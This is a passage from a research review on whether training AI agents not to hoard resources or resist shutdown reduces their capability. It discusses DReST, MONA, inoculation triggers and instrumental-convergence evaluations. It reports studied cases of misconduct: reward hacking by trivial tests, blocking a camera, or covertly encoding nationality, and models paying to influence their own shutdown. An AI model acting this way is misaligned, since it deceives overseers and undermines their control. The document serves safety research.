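Inoculation has a similar problem, because the instruction can become a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that taught a model to identify as Hitler whenever a question came in a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time. They then inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the original one. Some also did so when told never to adopt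 unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar effect with an invented marker word. Negating the instruction or replacing the marker with an English synonym often still brought out the bad behaviour.

Some changes to training reduce the leak. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, the rate of malicious answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions produced none. The same change did not help one of the other models they tested. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a version of inoculation that adds clean examples. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the unwanted behaviour leaked clearly less into prompts that contained no request for it. The original instruction could still bring out the behaviour strongly, which may be acceptable if only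 the developers know that instruction.

A better way to decorrelate resources from reward is to avoid giving the agent a convenient label to learn. The mouse could recognize a surplus maze only by the numbers of keys and chests. "Don't collect more keys than you can use" still depends on context, but it's the right rule for the agent to learn. Developers of an office agent could aim for the same result by putting some surplus jobs into every kind of work, including the simulated businesses, and varying everything about those jobs except that the agent already has enough resources.

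The unusual levels have to vary widely. In a further experiment with Cheese in the Corner, these levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, and the researchers then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training gave poor results for every region size they tried, although regret-based selection sometimes overcame the problem.

Developers could spread surplus jobs across every kind of work without fully decorrelating resources from reward. If a tenth of the jobs of each kind were enough, as in the mazes, money could still be worth gathering in the other nine-tenths. But developers can't include deployment itself in training, and an agent that can tell a simulated business from a real one could learn to show restraint only in simulations. The mice couldn't make that distinction, so their good behaviour isn't evidence of how such an agent would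 behave.

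## What the small reported costs measure

The second reply to the objection is that this kind of training has reduced performance only slightly where researchers have measured it. Most of the evidence comes from a method called DReST. Agents trained with it matched or beat ordinary agents on the researchers' measure of usefulness in most tests. Another method, MONA, lowered the reward a language model earned but improved the code it wrote.

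Whether these results answer the objection depends partly on what the researchers stopped rewarding, since an agent can stop trying to run for longer and still hoard money. It also depends on what they compared the agent with. An agent that stops early can score well against the best possible result for a run of that length, even if it would have achieved more by continuing.

### A button that buys time

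DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) is a training method meant to produce agents that don't resist shutdown. A trajectory is everything that happens between the start of an agent's run and its shutdown. The method's inventors worry that an agent that achieves more in a longer run has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Running time is a resource, because an agent with more of it can do more, so DReST applies a form of decorrelation to that one resource.

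The researchers want the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It should reliably choose the better of two equally long runs, but choose at random between a short run and a long one, however much better one of them is. They define preference purely by behaviour, so an agent that chooses at random between two options counts as having no preference between them.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using small grids where an agent has a few moves to collect coins before the run ends. One square is a shutdown-delay button, which gives the agent extra moves if it steps there. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent starts with two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. The button adds a third move, which lets the agent reach a coin worth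 4 instead. An ordinary agent rewarded for coins would learn to press the button every time.

A DReST agent plays the same grid many times in a row (64 times in the 2025 experiments and 32 in the 2026 ones) and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In the example, c/m is 1 for both the small coin without the button and the large coin with it, so dividing by m removes the payoff from extra time. The other factor discourages the agent from repeating the same length. It depends on k, the number of lengths available, and a, the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which both teams set to 0.9 for their main grid experiments.

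Suppose the agent pressed the button in each of the first four rounds. If it presses again in the fifth, the exponent is 4 − 4/2 = 2 and the reward is 0.9² = 0.81. If it doesn't press, the exponent is −2 and the reward is about 1.23. If it had pressed in only two of the first four rounds, either choice would have earned 1.

Over 32 rounds, an agent that always presses and takes the best coin earns about 15.9, while an agent that presses with probability one half averages about 32.7. An agent that strictly alternated would earn slightly more, but an agent without memory can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses every length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

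Outside a grid, developers will rarely know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the division, with one coin worth 1 and the other worth from 0.01 to 100. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the agents still chose the less attractive length in at least roughly a ninth of rounds, so a rough estimate of m would probably be good enough.

### Full marks for fewer coins

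Both teams score their agents on two measures. Neutrality is the randomness of the agent's choice between lengths, calculated as

neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

Usefulness is

usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

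where E(C | L = l) is the expected value of the coins collected in runs of length l, and the maximum is over all possible policies. In other words, it is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only the coins available in a run of the length it chose.

The table applies both measures to four agents in the grid with coins worth 2 and 4.

| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
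|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses and takes the 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Never presses and takes the 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Presses half the time and takes the best coin either way | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always presses but reaches the 4 only three times in four | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

DReST aims for the agent that presses half the time. This agent collects a quarter fewer coins than the agent that always presses, but its usefulness score is no lower because the metric doesn't compare short runs with long ones. Even an agent that never presses gets the maximum usefulness score, though it collects only half as many coins as it could. The clumsy agent in the bottom row collects as many coins as the ideal DReST agent but scores only 0.75.

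Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could then get the top score only by always choosing the longer run. By their definition, such an agent would prefer longer runs, and they think an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues give the same reason.

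This is a sensible way to check whether an agent has learned the intended behaviour, but it can't show that the behaviour doesn't reduce capability. In the example grid, pressing the button leads to more coins, but training scores both choices equally. This is like deducting points from the office agent whenever it asks for money, even when the request would have saved time. The objection predicts a loss in such a case, and the agent does collect a quarter fewer coins.

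Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar criticism. He compares a useful and neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they reason that they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, the agent does its best with whatever running time it has and ignores that it could get more.

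Thorstad adds that putting more coins within reach of an agent that presses the button can make the loss as large as we like. That is true of the number of coins, but when there are two lengths, the neutral agent can't lose more than half of what an ordinary agent collects, because it still gets the full amount in half of its runs. With ten lengths, it could lose up to 90%.

The DReST researchers argue that real work would suffer less than performance in a grid. In a grid, the agent chooses its running time, but in deployment it can usually only change the odds of an early shutdown, and doing so often makes its work worse. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between running times wouldn't make that sacrifice, just as it would be odd to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pay someone to bias the coin. Such an agent would work as if it couldn't affect its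 running time. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person could still be good at their job, but Cullen and colleagues leave measuring how well such agents do overall to future work.

### Training time and unfamiliar grids

Thornley and colleagues use the term "shutdownability tax" for the extra training that DReST needs. They had reason to expect a large tax, because a DReST agent's reward in each round depends on what it did in earlier rounds. In their main grid, the agent could make four moves, or eight if it pressed the button, and the coins were worth 1, 2 and 3. They trained ten DReST agents and ten ordinary ones for 131,072 rounds each. The DReST agents became useful about as quickly as the ordinary ones. Thornley and colleagues explain that an agent learns in every round both to vary its running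 time and to collect coins.

By the end of training, the DReST agents scored 0.900 on usefulness, about 4% below the ordinary agents' 0.936. They scored 0.99 on neutrality, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary agents. The small gap in usefulness appeared even though that measure ignores the lower value of the coins available in short runs. The best coin was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it, so a perfectly neutral agent would also collect about 17% less coin value than one that always pressed the button.

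These agents learned and acted in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained every agent for 100 million moves.

| Algorithm | Usefulness of ordinary agents | Usefulness of DReST agents | Neutrality of DReST agents |
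|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were about 11% more useful than the ordinary agents with PPO and 17% more useful with A2C. Cullen and colleagues first reported the A2C figure as 18% but later revised it to 17%, which matches the rounded scores in the table. The ordinary agents had a neutrality of 0. The DReST agents also overtook them in usefulness on the test grids within the first 10 million moves, even though they played each grid 32 times in a row and so saw fewer different grids in that time.

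On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random keeps DReST agents from overfitting, which means learning the details of the training grids too closely to cope with new ones. They point out that other ways of adding randomness to training have a similar effect. If they are right, a better remedy for overfitting might help the ordinary agents just as much, and the DReST agents' gain on new grids has little to do with removing the payoff from extra time.

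Higher usefulness also doesn't always mean more coins. Suppose that every test grid offered 2 coins without the button and 4 with it, that the ordinary PPO agents always pressed the button, and that the DReST agents pressed it half the time and were equally skilled at both lengths. The DReST agents would then collect 0.742 × 3 ≈ 2.2 coins per run and the ordinary agents 0.667 × 4 ≈ 2.7, so the DReST agents would have 11% higher usefulness but collect 17% fewer coins. On the same assumptions about the agents, DReST agents would collect more only in grids where the button raised the available coins by less than about 25%, or about 40% with A2C.

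### Language models that choose when to stop

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. For each one, the model chose whether to press the button and which coin to take. On 1,000 test questions, the ordinary model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model made the same choices 436 times. The other 564 times, it took the smaller coin without pressing the button. Both models had a usefulness of 1.000. The DReST model got close to that score almost as quickly as the ordinary model but took much longer to reach it.

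We can estimate how much coin value the DReST model gave up from how the researchers generated the questions. They drew the smaller coin's value at random between 30 and 50, and the larger coin's between that value and 55, so the coins were worth about 40 and 48 on average. The DReST model took the smaller coin in 564 questions. Averaged over all the questions, it gave up about 4.5 in coin value per question, or 9% of what the ordinary model collected. The loss is this small mainly because the two coins were worth similar amounts.

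The team also tested whether training on these choices changes what a model will do to avoid an early shutdown. On 100 questions, the ordinary model chose to influence a human overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. A model that had merely learned to answer at random would score about the same as the DReST model.

The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, in which a model can accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one example, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of a later one, with a score of 9, so the expected score is 6.0. If the model spends some of its time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, both scores fall by a point, but the expected score rises to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5.

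A model that wanted the best speech on average would change the odds of each shutdown time. A neutral model would decline, because doing so would make the speech worse whichever shutdown time came up. The researchers want the model to decline, so the better their training works, the lower the expected score on such tasks. In this example, the expected score falls by half a point. This loss hardly matters if the mayor's staff can give the model more time, but it might matter if they left it working overnight.

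In June, the team reported that DReST training cut the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. In October 2026, they reported new experiments with four models, most of them larger, which saw the options in random order and reasoned briefly before answering. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST lowered the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, including from 87% to 68% in Qwen3-14B and from 98% to 93% in Gemma 4 12B. Where paying would have raised the expected score only slightly, the share fell by 17 to 27 points.

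When influencing shutdown improved the work without making it worse at either shutdown time, these models still did it at least 95% of the time, so they hadn't just become random or indifferent to their work. Their usefulness was between 0.990 and 0.998, compared with 0.999 or more for the ordinary models. But all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in most cases on the main test. A small loss of usefulness is less impressive when the training has only partly worked, since training that changed nothing would cause no loss.

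### Approval in place of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) stopped rewarding something much broader than running time. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. They were especially concerned about multi-step hacks, because an early step can look harmless even when its only purpose is to make a later cheat possible.

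Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the reward that follows. MONA credits it only with

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

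If an office agent asked for a bigger budget, ordinary training would reward the request whenever the money led to a better result. MONA would reward it only if the overseer expected the money to help. So MONA can still reward an agent for gathering resources, such as a cash reserve the overseer thinks is wise. But the agent would get no credit for gathering resources whose value the overseer didn't foresee.

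Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded correct tests but didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

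The developers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. We therefore can't infer much from the size of the improvement about a model that tries to code well from the start. The direction is still informative, because measured reward fell while the ability the developers cared about rose.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In these invented applications, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it made an English applicant's finances sound worse than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The model trained with MONA scored about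 as well as possible without using nationality. It earned less reward because it didn't discriminate, not because it was less capable.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The run ended when a camera detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushed both into the hole, earning nearly twice the intended reward. With MONA, it pushed in only one block, as the researchers wanted.

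This grid also shows when MONA could make an agent less capable. The researchers added errors to the overseer's judgments and varied how many steps ahead the training counted rewards. With large errors, an agent trained only on immediate reward and approval did worse at the task. Counting rewards a few steps further ahead helped, but counting them too far ahead brought back the cheating. The performance of an office agent trained with MONA would likewise depend on how well its overseer can predict which jobs need money.

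Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition", and say it may perform worse. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still catch most reward hacking in other ways.

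In all three settings, the ordinary agents learned from a reward they could exploit. Beating an agent that has learned to cheat doesn't show that MONA would match ordinary training with a correct reward, which is the comparison needed to assess the objection.

### Two older experiments

Two older projects dealt with power more directly. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 2023, contains 134 text adventure games whose scenes are labelled for harmful behaviour, including power-seeking, so researchers can compare an agent's conduct with its score. Its creators found some tension between scoring well and behaving well, but they could also steer agents towards less harmful play. Because power could still pay off in these games, the steering didn't test what happens when power stops paying off in training.

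In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life. They penalised an agent for changing its ability to pursue an unrelated, randomly generated goal. Both breaking things and gaining power change that ability. The agent caused fewer side effects and still completed its task, and they described the overhead as modest. But their aim was to prevent collateral damage, and modest overhead in such a game is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect an agent running a firm, where raising money is part of the task.

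Keys and Chests is still the closest to a direct test of the experiments discussed here, because surplus keys were worthless in some of its mazes and the researchers also measured how well the mice did when keys were scarce.

### What a fair test would compare

In a fair test for the office agent, developers would train one copy of a model on their usual jobs and another copy with decorrelation, using the same computing time and tuning effort for both. If the second copy needs thousands of additional well-funded jobs, the first should get equal extra training on whatever the developers consider most useful. Otherwise the test would leave out any capability lost by using training time on surplus jobs. Both copies should also get the best available remedies for overfitting, so that a side benefit such as the one in the DReST grids doesn't hide a loss.

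The test jobs should be new to both agents, and many should be jobs where more money, time or access helps. The mix of jobs should match deployment, and the developers should report the results for each kind of job separately. If money is short in 80% of jobs, a loss of one percentage point on those jobs and a gain of four points on the rest would leave the average unchanged, but the agent would be worse for anyone who used it only for underfunded jobs.

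The main score should be how much of the work the agent finished to the required standard, minus the cost of any resources it used. Developers should compare that score with the best possible result for the job, including results that require getting more resources first. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, they would divide by 4 whether or not the agent pressed the button, so the perfectly neutral agent would score 0.75 instead of 1.

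Someone also has to check the agents' work with a measure that wasn't used in training, as Farquhar and colleagues did with separate coding tests.

The developers should also check that the decorrelation worked by giving both agents jobs with more money than they could use and measuring how much more each tries to raise. They could repeat the comparison with different shares of surplus jobs in training to see how much capability the agents lose for each reduction in hoarding. If the developers test only one mild version and find no measurable loss, they still won't know what stronger training would do.

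Small losses are hard to detect. If the ordinary agent completes 80% of its jobs, developers would need about 25,000 independent test jobs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 79% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop to 75% would take about 1,100. Giving both agents the same jobs would reduce these numbers, but developers would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs of the same method can produce different agents. With a few hundred jobs, developers could easily find no significant difference even if the loss were large enough for customers to notice.

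Tests of open-ended work also have to last long enough for reserves to matter. In a simulated firm that runs for one good quarter, an agent that keeps no spare cash will look better than one that does, even if the first agent would go bankrupt as soon as it had a bad quarter.

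## Can an agent keep the skill without the drive?

Suppose decorrelation works, and the office agent stops asking for money once it has enough. If it still understands that money helps when a budget is short, it can still seek money as a means to any goal it has, including one its developers never intended, and the training seems to have achieved little. If it no longer understands when money helps, it has become worse at its job. Both replies to the objection face this dilemma, since both are meant to show that an agent can be made safer while staying about as capable as before.

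Writers on AI safety describe a similar difficulty with deception. Deceiving people sometimes helps a system reach its goals, so developers have to make this untrue, hide it from the system or stop the system from acting on it. Hiding it is hard because a capable system can infer it from other facts. A system taught that the earth is flat could still work out the truth by comparing shadows in two cities, and removing its knowledge of trigonometry would ruin it for other work. An office agent that compares prices and plans projects likewise knows enough to work out that spare cash is useful.

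So decorrelation can't rely on the agent's ignorance. The obvious solution is to remove only the intrinsic value the agent places on money and keep its judgement of when money helps.

### Four office agents

On paper, at least, judgement and attachment can vary separately.

| Can judge when money helps | Values money for itself | When the budget is short | When the budget is ample |
|---|---|---|---|
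| Yes | No | Raises money | Gets on with the job |
| Yes | Yes | Raises money | Raises money anyway |
| No | Yes | Raises money | Raises money anyway |
| No | No | Goes without | Gets on with the job |

Once some training jobs have ample budgets, an agent with good judgement and no attachment to money does best. An agent that has good judgement but is attached to money can improve by losing the attachment while keeping all of its skill.

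An agent that cannot judge which jobs require money relies on its attachment to money instead. If training removes that attachment, the agent will go without money in jobs where it needs it, so the objection is right about this agent. Developers can avoid the loss only by teaching it to judge, which takes practice on both kinds of job.

Such attachments can be useful shortcuts. Marklund and colleagues mention an idea from evolutionary biology that built-in desires for food and play exist because they speed up learning, even though food and play contribute to genetic fitness only indirectly. Engineers do something similar in reward shaping. They reward an agent for progress as well as success because success alone is too rare to learn from.

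When an agent with judgement loses its attachment to resources, it stops gathering them once gathering no longer helps. It may also gather more carefully. A forum essay on AI alignment gives the example of a chef who needs cocoa for a cake. The chef won't smash the eggs in the rush to the shop, because the cake needs eggs too. Someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake wouldn't have that reason to spare them. Similarly, an agent that raises money only for a project has a reason not to wreck the project while raising it. But this protects only what the goal requires, and the chef might still treat a taxi driver badly on the way.

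The agent's goal may itself be bad. If the office agent has learned to pursue the number of invoices marked as paid, wider access to the accounts would help it mark more of them, so it would seek that access even if it did not value access for its own sake. An agent may also keep gathering resources if its goal has no natural end. An agent that has to open three chests needs only three keys, but one that wants as much profit as possible may never reach a point where more capital is useless. Decorrelation is aimed at Hubinger's worry that a model will come to value power for its own sake, and it does not address Bostrom's thesis about useful means.

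### When the attachment makes the agent worse

The objection assumes that wanting resources more does not make an agent less capable. Marklund and colleagues give a three-state counterexample, in which a bonus for being in the middle state kept the agent from ever moving on to the goal.

Their theorem replaces that arbitrary bonus with a general definition. The value of a state, V\*, is how much more than the average reward an agent can expect to collect from there if it acts as well as possible. A faulty reward function r̂ conflates reward with value to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling,

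r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward and β is between 0 and 1. When β is 1, the agent's reward is simply the value of the state it is in.

Suppose again that the goal gives a reward of 100 and that each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred. The middle state's reward is −1, but its value is close to the goal's because it is only one step away. Their values are about 97 and 99 above the waiting state's. Mixing in 3% of the value raises the middle state's reward from −1 to about 1.9 per step, while an agent that keeps moving on averages only about 1. The agent therefore stays in the middle state, where its true average reward is −1. This switch happens when β, the fraction of value mixed in, passes about 2%. The theorem shows that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

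It is so fragile because the environment makes the rewarding state hard to revisit and the useful but unrewarding middle state easy to revisit. If attempts to leave the waiting state succeeded half the time, β would have to exceed about 58% before the agent got stuck, and if they always succeeded, no degree of conflation would trap it. The problem also disappears if the agent can't stay in the middle state.

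Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment where agents learned to play Atari games using reward functions learned from data. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, after which the game ends. Being at the top of the ladder is usually a step towards success, so the learned reward function gave some credit for it, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

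Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands obsessively. A good therapist asks a patient to wait a minute before washing, then to wait longer and longer. If the reward function gives credit for each successful short wait, the AI therapist can keep collecting credit by never moving on to longer waits, since a cured patient would leave and the credit would end.

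Running a firm has both features that make the three-state example fragile, because big sales are rare but there is always another investor to meet. The objection to decorrelation looked strongest for open-ended work such as this, but an attachment to money could also do the most harm to that kind of work.

Decorrelation could therefore make the agent more capable overall. In the earlier example, money is short in 90% of jobs, where raising it nets 9 and skipping it nets 6. In the other 10%, skipping nets 6. Suppose decorrelation makes the agent a little too reluctant, so that it fails to raise money in one in twenty of the jobs where money is short. That loses 0.135 per job on average. Without decorrelation, the agent raises money in the well-funded jobs too. If it makes a single needless request in each of those jobs and nets 5, it loses an average of 0.1 per job, so decorrelation makes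 it slightly worse. If it keeps raising money until the job nets only 2, it loses an average of 0.4, so decorrelation improves it by about 0.27 per job.

The mice in Keys and Chests, which stopped hoarding and still did well when keys were scarce, come close to a real case.

The theorem is about faulty reward functions, though, and adding well-funded jobs won't help if the score in those jobs still rewards getting money. Reward functions learned from people's choices may well have this fault. People often prefer a step for what they expect it to lead to, and Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of such choices, a standard method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. When people compare single steps, value replaces reward completely. Well-funded jobs might reduce this problem, since someone who knows that extra money is useless has no reason to prefer a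 step that obtains it. Their choices would at least give the reward function examples in which money has no value.

### How well models judge what they need

Resolving the dilemma depends on agents being able to tell when a resource helps. Current language models are not especially good at this. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models, partway through coding tasks, had to name their first choice of resource. At least 95% of the time, three of them chose feedback from running their code.

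On single-function tasks, those three models got only 10–27% of the improvement that the best choice at each point would have given them, which is less than they would have got by picking a resource at random. GPT-5.6 varied its requests more and did slightly better than random choice on these tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On tasks involving whole code repositories, all four models would have done better by always asking for information.

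Asking for the same thing nearly every time looks more like a habit than a judgement. The experiment can't show whether the models valued feedback for itself or overestimated how much it would help. Either way, they could use resources but weren't very good at choosing them, so training that weakened the habit might leave them with no better way to choose. They would have lost little here, since the habit did worse than chance.

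*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares how language models perform in two kinds of grid world, one where the agent needs a key to open a door and one that has a key but no door. The models did slightly worse in the grid without a door, even though it is easier. The paper conjectures that they had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress the association when the key was useless. If so, a mild attachment to keys from earlier training made the models slightly worse at reaching the goal.

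### Whether hard tasks require the drive

Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that skill and drive are hard to separate. Soares uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour, specifically the persistence that MIRI considers necessary for long tasks. A blender doesn't want apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. On this view, it is nearly a contradiction to expect an agent to do long tasks without wanting anything.

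Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Humans pursued food, warmth and admiration, which led them to have many descendants, and later invented birth control. An agent could likewise do well on long tasks in training while pursuing a mix of things that were correlated with reward.

This supports decorrelation more than it undermines it, because the skill then doesn't depend on having money as a target. But a persistent agent with the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle and look for resources to get around it. A later reviewer of the post pointed out that an agent can also want to act with integrity, and that this desire could outweigh its pursuit of the target when the two conflict.

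Rob Bensinger makes a more sweeping argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, also from 2023. He argues that the danger is in the task, whatever the agent is like. If a plan were picked at random, with some weighting by length, from all the plans that would succeed at something superhumanly difficult, such as inventing fast software emulations of human brains, he expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Such a hard task usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things, and a plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Human bodies and the things people need to live are resources, and people could be a threat because they might build a rival system.

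If that were right, removing an agent's drive to gather resources would be almost pointless for hard tasks, because any plan that worked would involve gathering them anyway.

Alex Turner replies that Bensinger's claim is different from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence means that most *goals* favour actions such as gaining power, whereas Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner's theorems are about how many goals favour such actions, so they don't establish anything about the proportion of successful plans that are dangerous.

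Turner also argues that the claim about plans depends on the agent's make-up. To say what most plans are like, we need to know how likely each plan is to be chosen. One way to choose is to pick at random, weighted by length, but an agent that is averse to lying would choose differently. The world determines which plans are possible and how likely each one is to work. Turner calls the loss in the chance of success from sticking to safe plans the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but an agent incurs it only if its make-up leads it to stick to safe plans.

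Suppose an office agent has to get a permit by Friday and can think of a thousand plans that might work, 990 of which involve using a colleague's password without permission. An agent that chose at random would use the password 99% of the time. But if the best plan has a 95% chance of working and the best plan without the password has a 93% chance, following the rule lowers the agent's chance of success by only two percentage points. An agent that cares only about success will use the password even if only ten of the thousand plans involve it, as long as one of those ten is the best.

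Some tasks may have no safe plan, and Turner accepts that in those cases the danger is in the task. Turner also doesn't argue that advanced AI will be safe, and allows that someone could still conjecture that training hard for success will by default produce agents that choose dangerous plans. That conjecture is about what training does to agents, so evidence about training can count for or against it.

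If a job needs more money than the agent has, going without it makes success less likely, whatever the agent values. When the job already has enough, not seeking more saves time without hurting the agent's chance of success. Decorrelation reduces capability when the restraint an agent learned in well-funded jobs spreads to jobs where money matters. By Bensinger's argument, this loss would be serious if the most valuable tasks are also ones that can't succeed without vast resources, but the problem hardly arises for an agent that does bookkeeping.

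### Inclinations that rose and fell

If the drive were inseparable from the skill, models should show more of the drive as training makes them better at solving problems. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its later training. The model had first learned to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then taught it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

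At each point the model answered the same 76 test items, which describe situations where it might evade shutdown, hack a computer, copy itself, hide its behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive someone. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed such behaviour, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | Agreement between judges |
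|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rise and fall fits poorly with any simple account in which reinforcement learning steadily produces a drive for power. Between the first and last rows, 13 items changed from instrumental to not, and only 3 changed the other way. A two-sided sign test on those 16 changes gives p ≈ 0.02. In a larger model of the same family, which was tested only before preference tuning and at the end, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. In that model, 17 items changed from instrumental to not and 7 changed the other way, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.06.

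The peak of 46.1% is less certain than it looks because the judges agreed on barely more than half the responses at that step, compared with an average of 69% across all 16 points. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so some of the later responses may have been cut off before the model reached a plan. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

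A bigger limitation for decorrelation is that nobody varied whether acquiring resources helped. Alparslan and colleagues note that solving mathematics or coding problems gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone. Harris's prediction concerns long, open-ended tasks, where acquiring resources often helps. The study shows that, at least in one model family, a model can undergo extensive training in problem-solving and end up giving fewer instrumental responses, but we can't tell from it whether the same would happen in a simulated business.

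*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* uses the same 76 items to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes a model's responses. One addition told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be open and comply with human overrides. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model, 81.7% of responses were instrumental with the first addition and 2.8% with the second.

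Refusals explain only a little of this, since they rose only from 12.7% to 19.7%. The rate for the base version of the same model, which was not trained to follow instructions, fell much less, from 60.0% to 25.4%. Among the instruction-trained models, the larger ones had slightly lower rates than the smaller ones under the restraining prompt, though differences of a few points mean little with so few items.

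A single set of weights can therefore produce either kind of response, so a low rate of instrumental behaviour doesn't show that the model has lost the ability. This is good for capability, but it leaves a safety problem, because anyone who can write the prompt can bring the behaviour out again. According to the paper, this is a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download. The tests also didn't measure whether the model completed the tasks equally well under both prompts, so they don't show whether a model that follows an instruction not to seize resources is good at deciding when it needs some.

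### Limiting the appetite

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) is more pessimistic about training. It argues that AI systems that don't care about acquiring resources would plausibly be better, but that instrumental convergence and the many training tasks that reward gathering resources may make the drive hard to prevent. It therefore proposes shaping the drive so that each extra unit of resources matters less to the system than the last.

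Its suggested target is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

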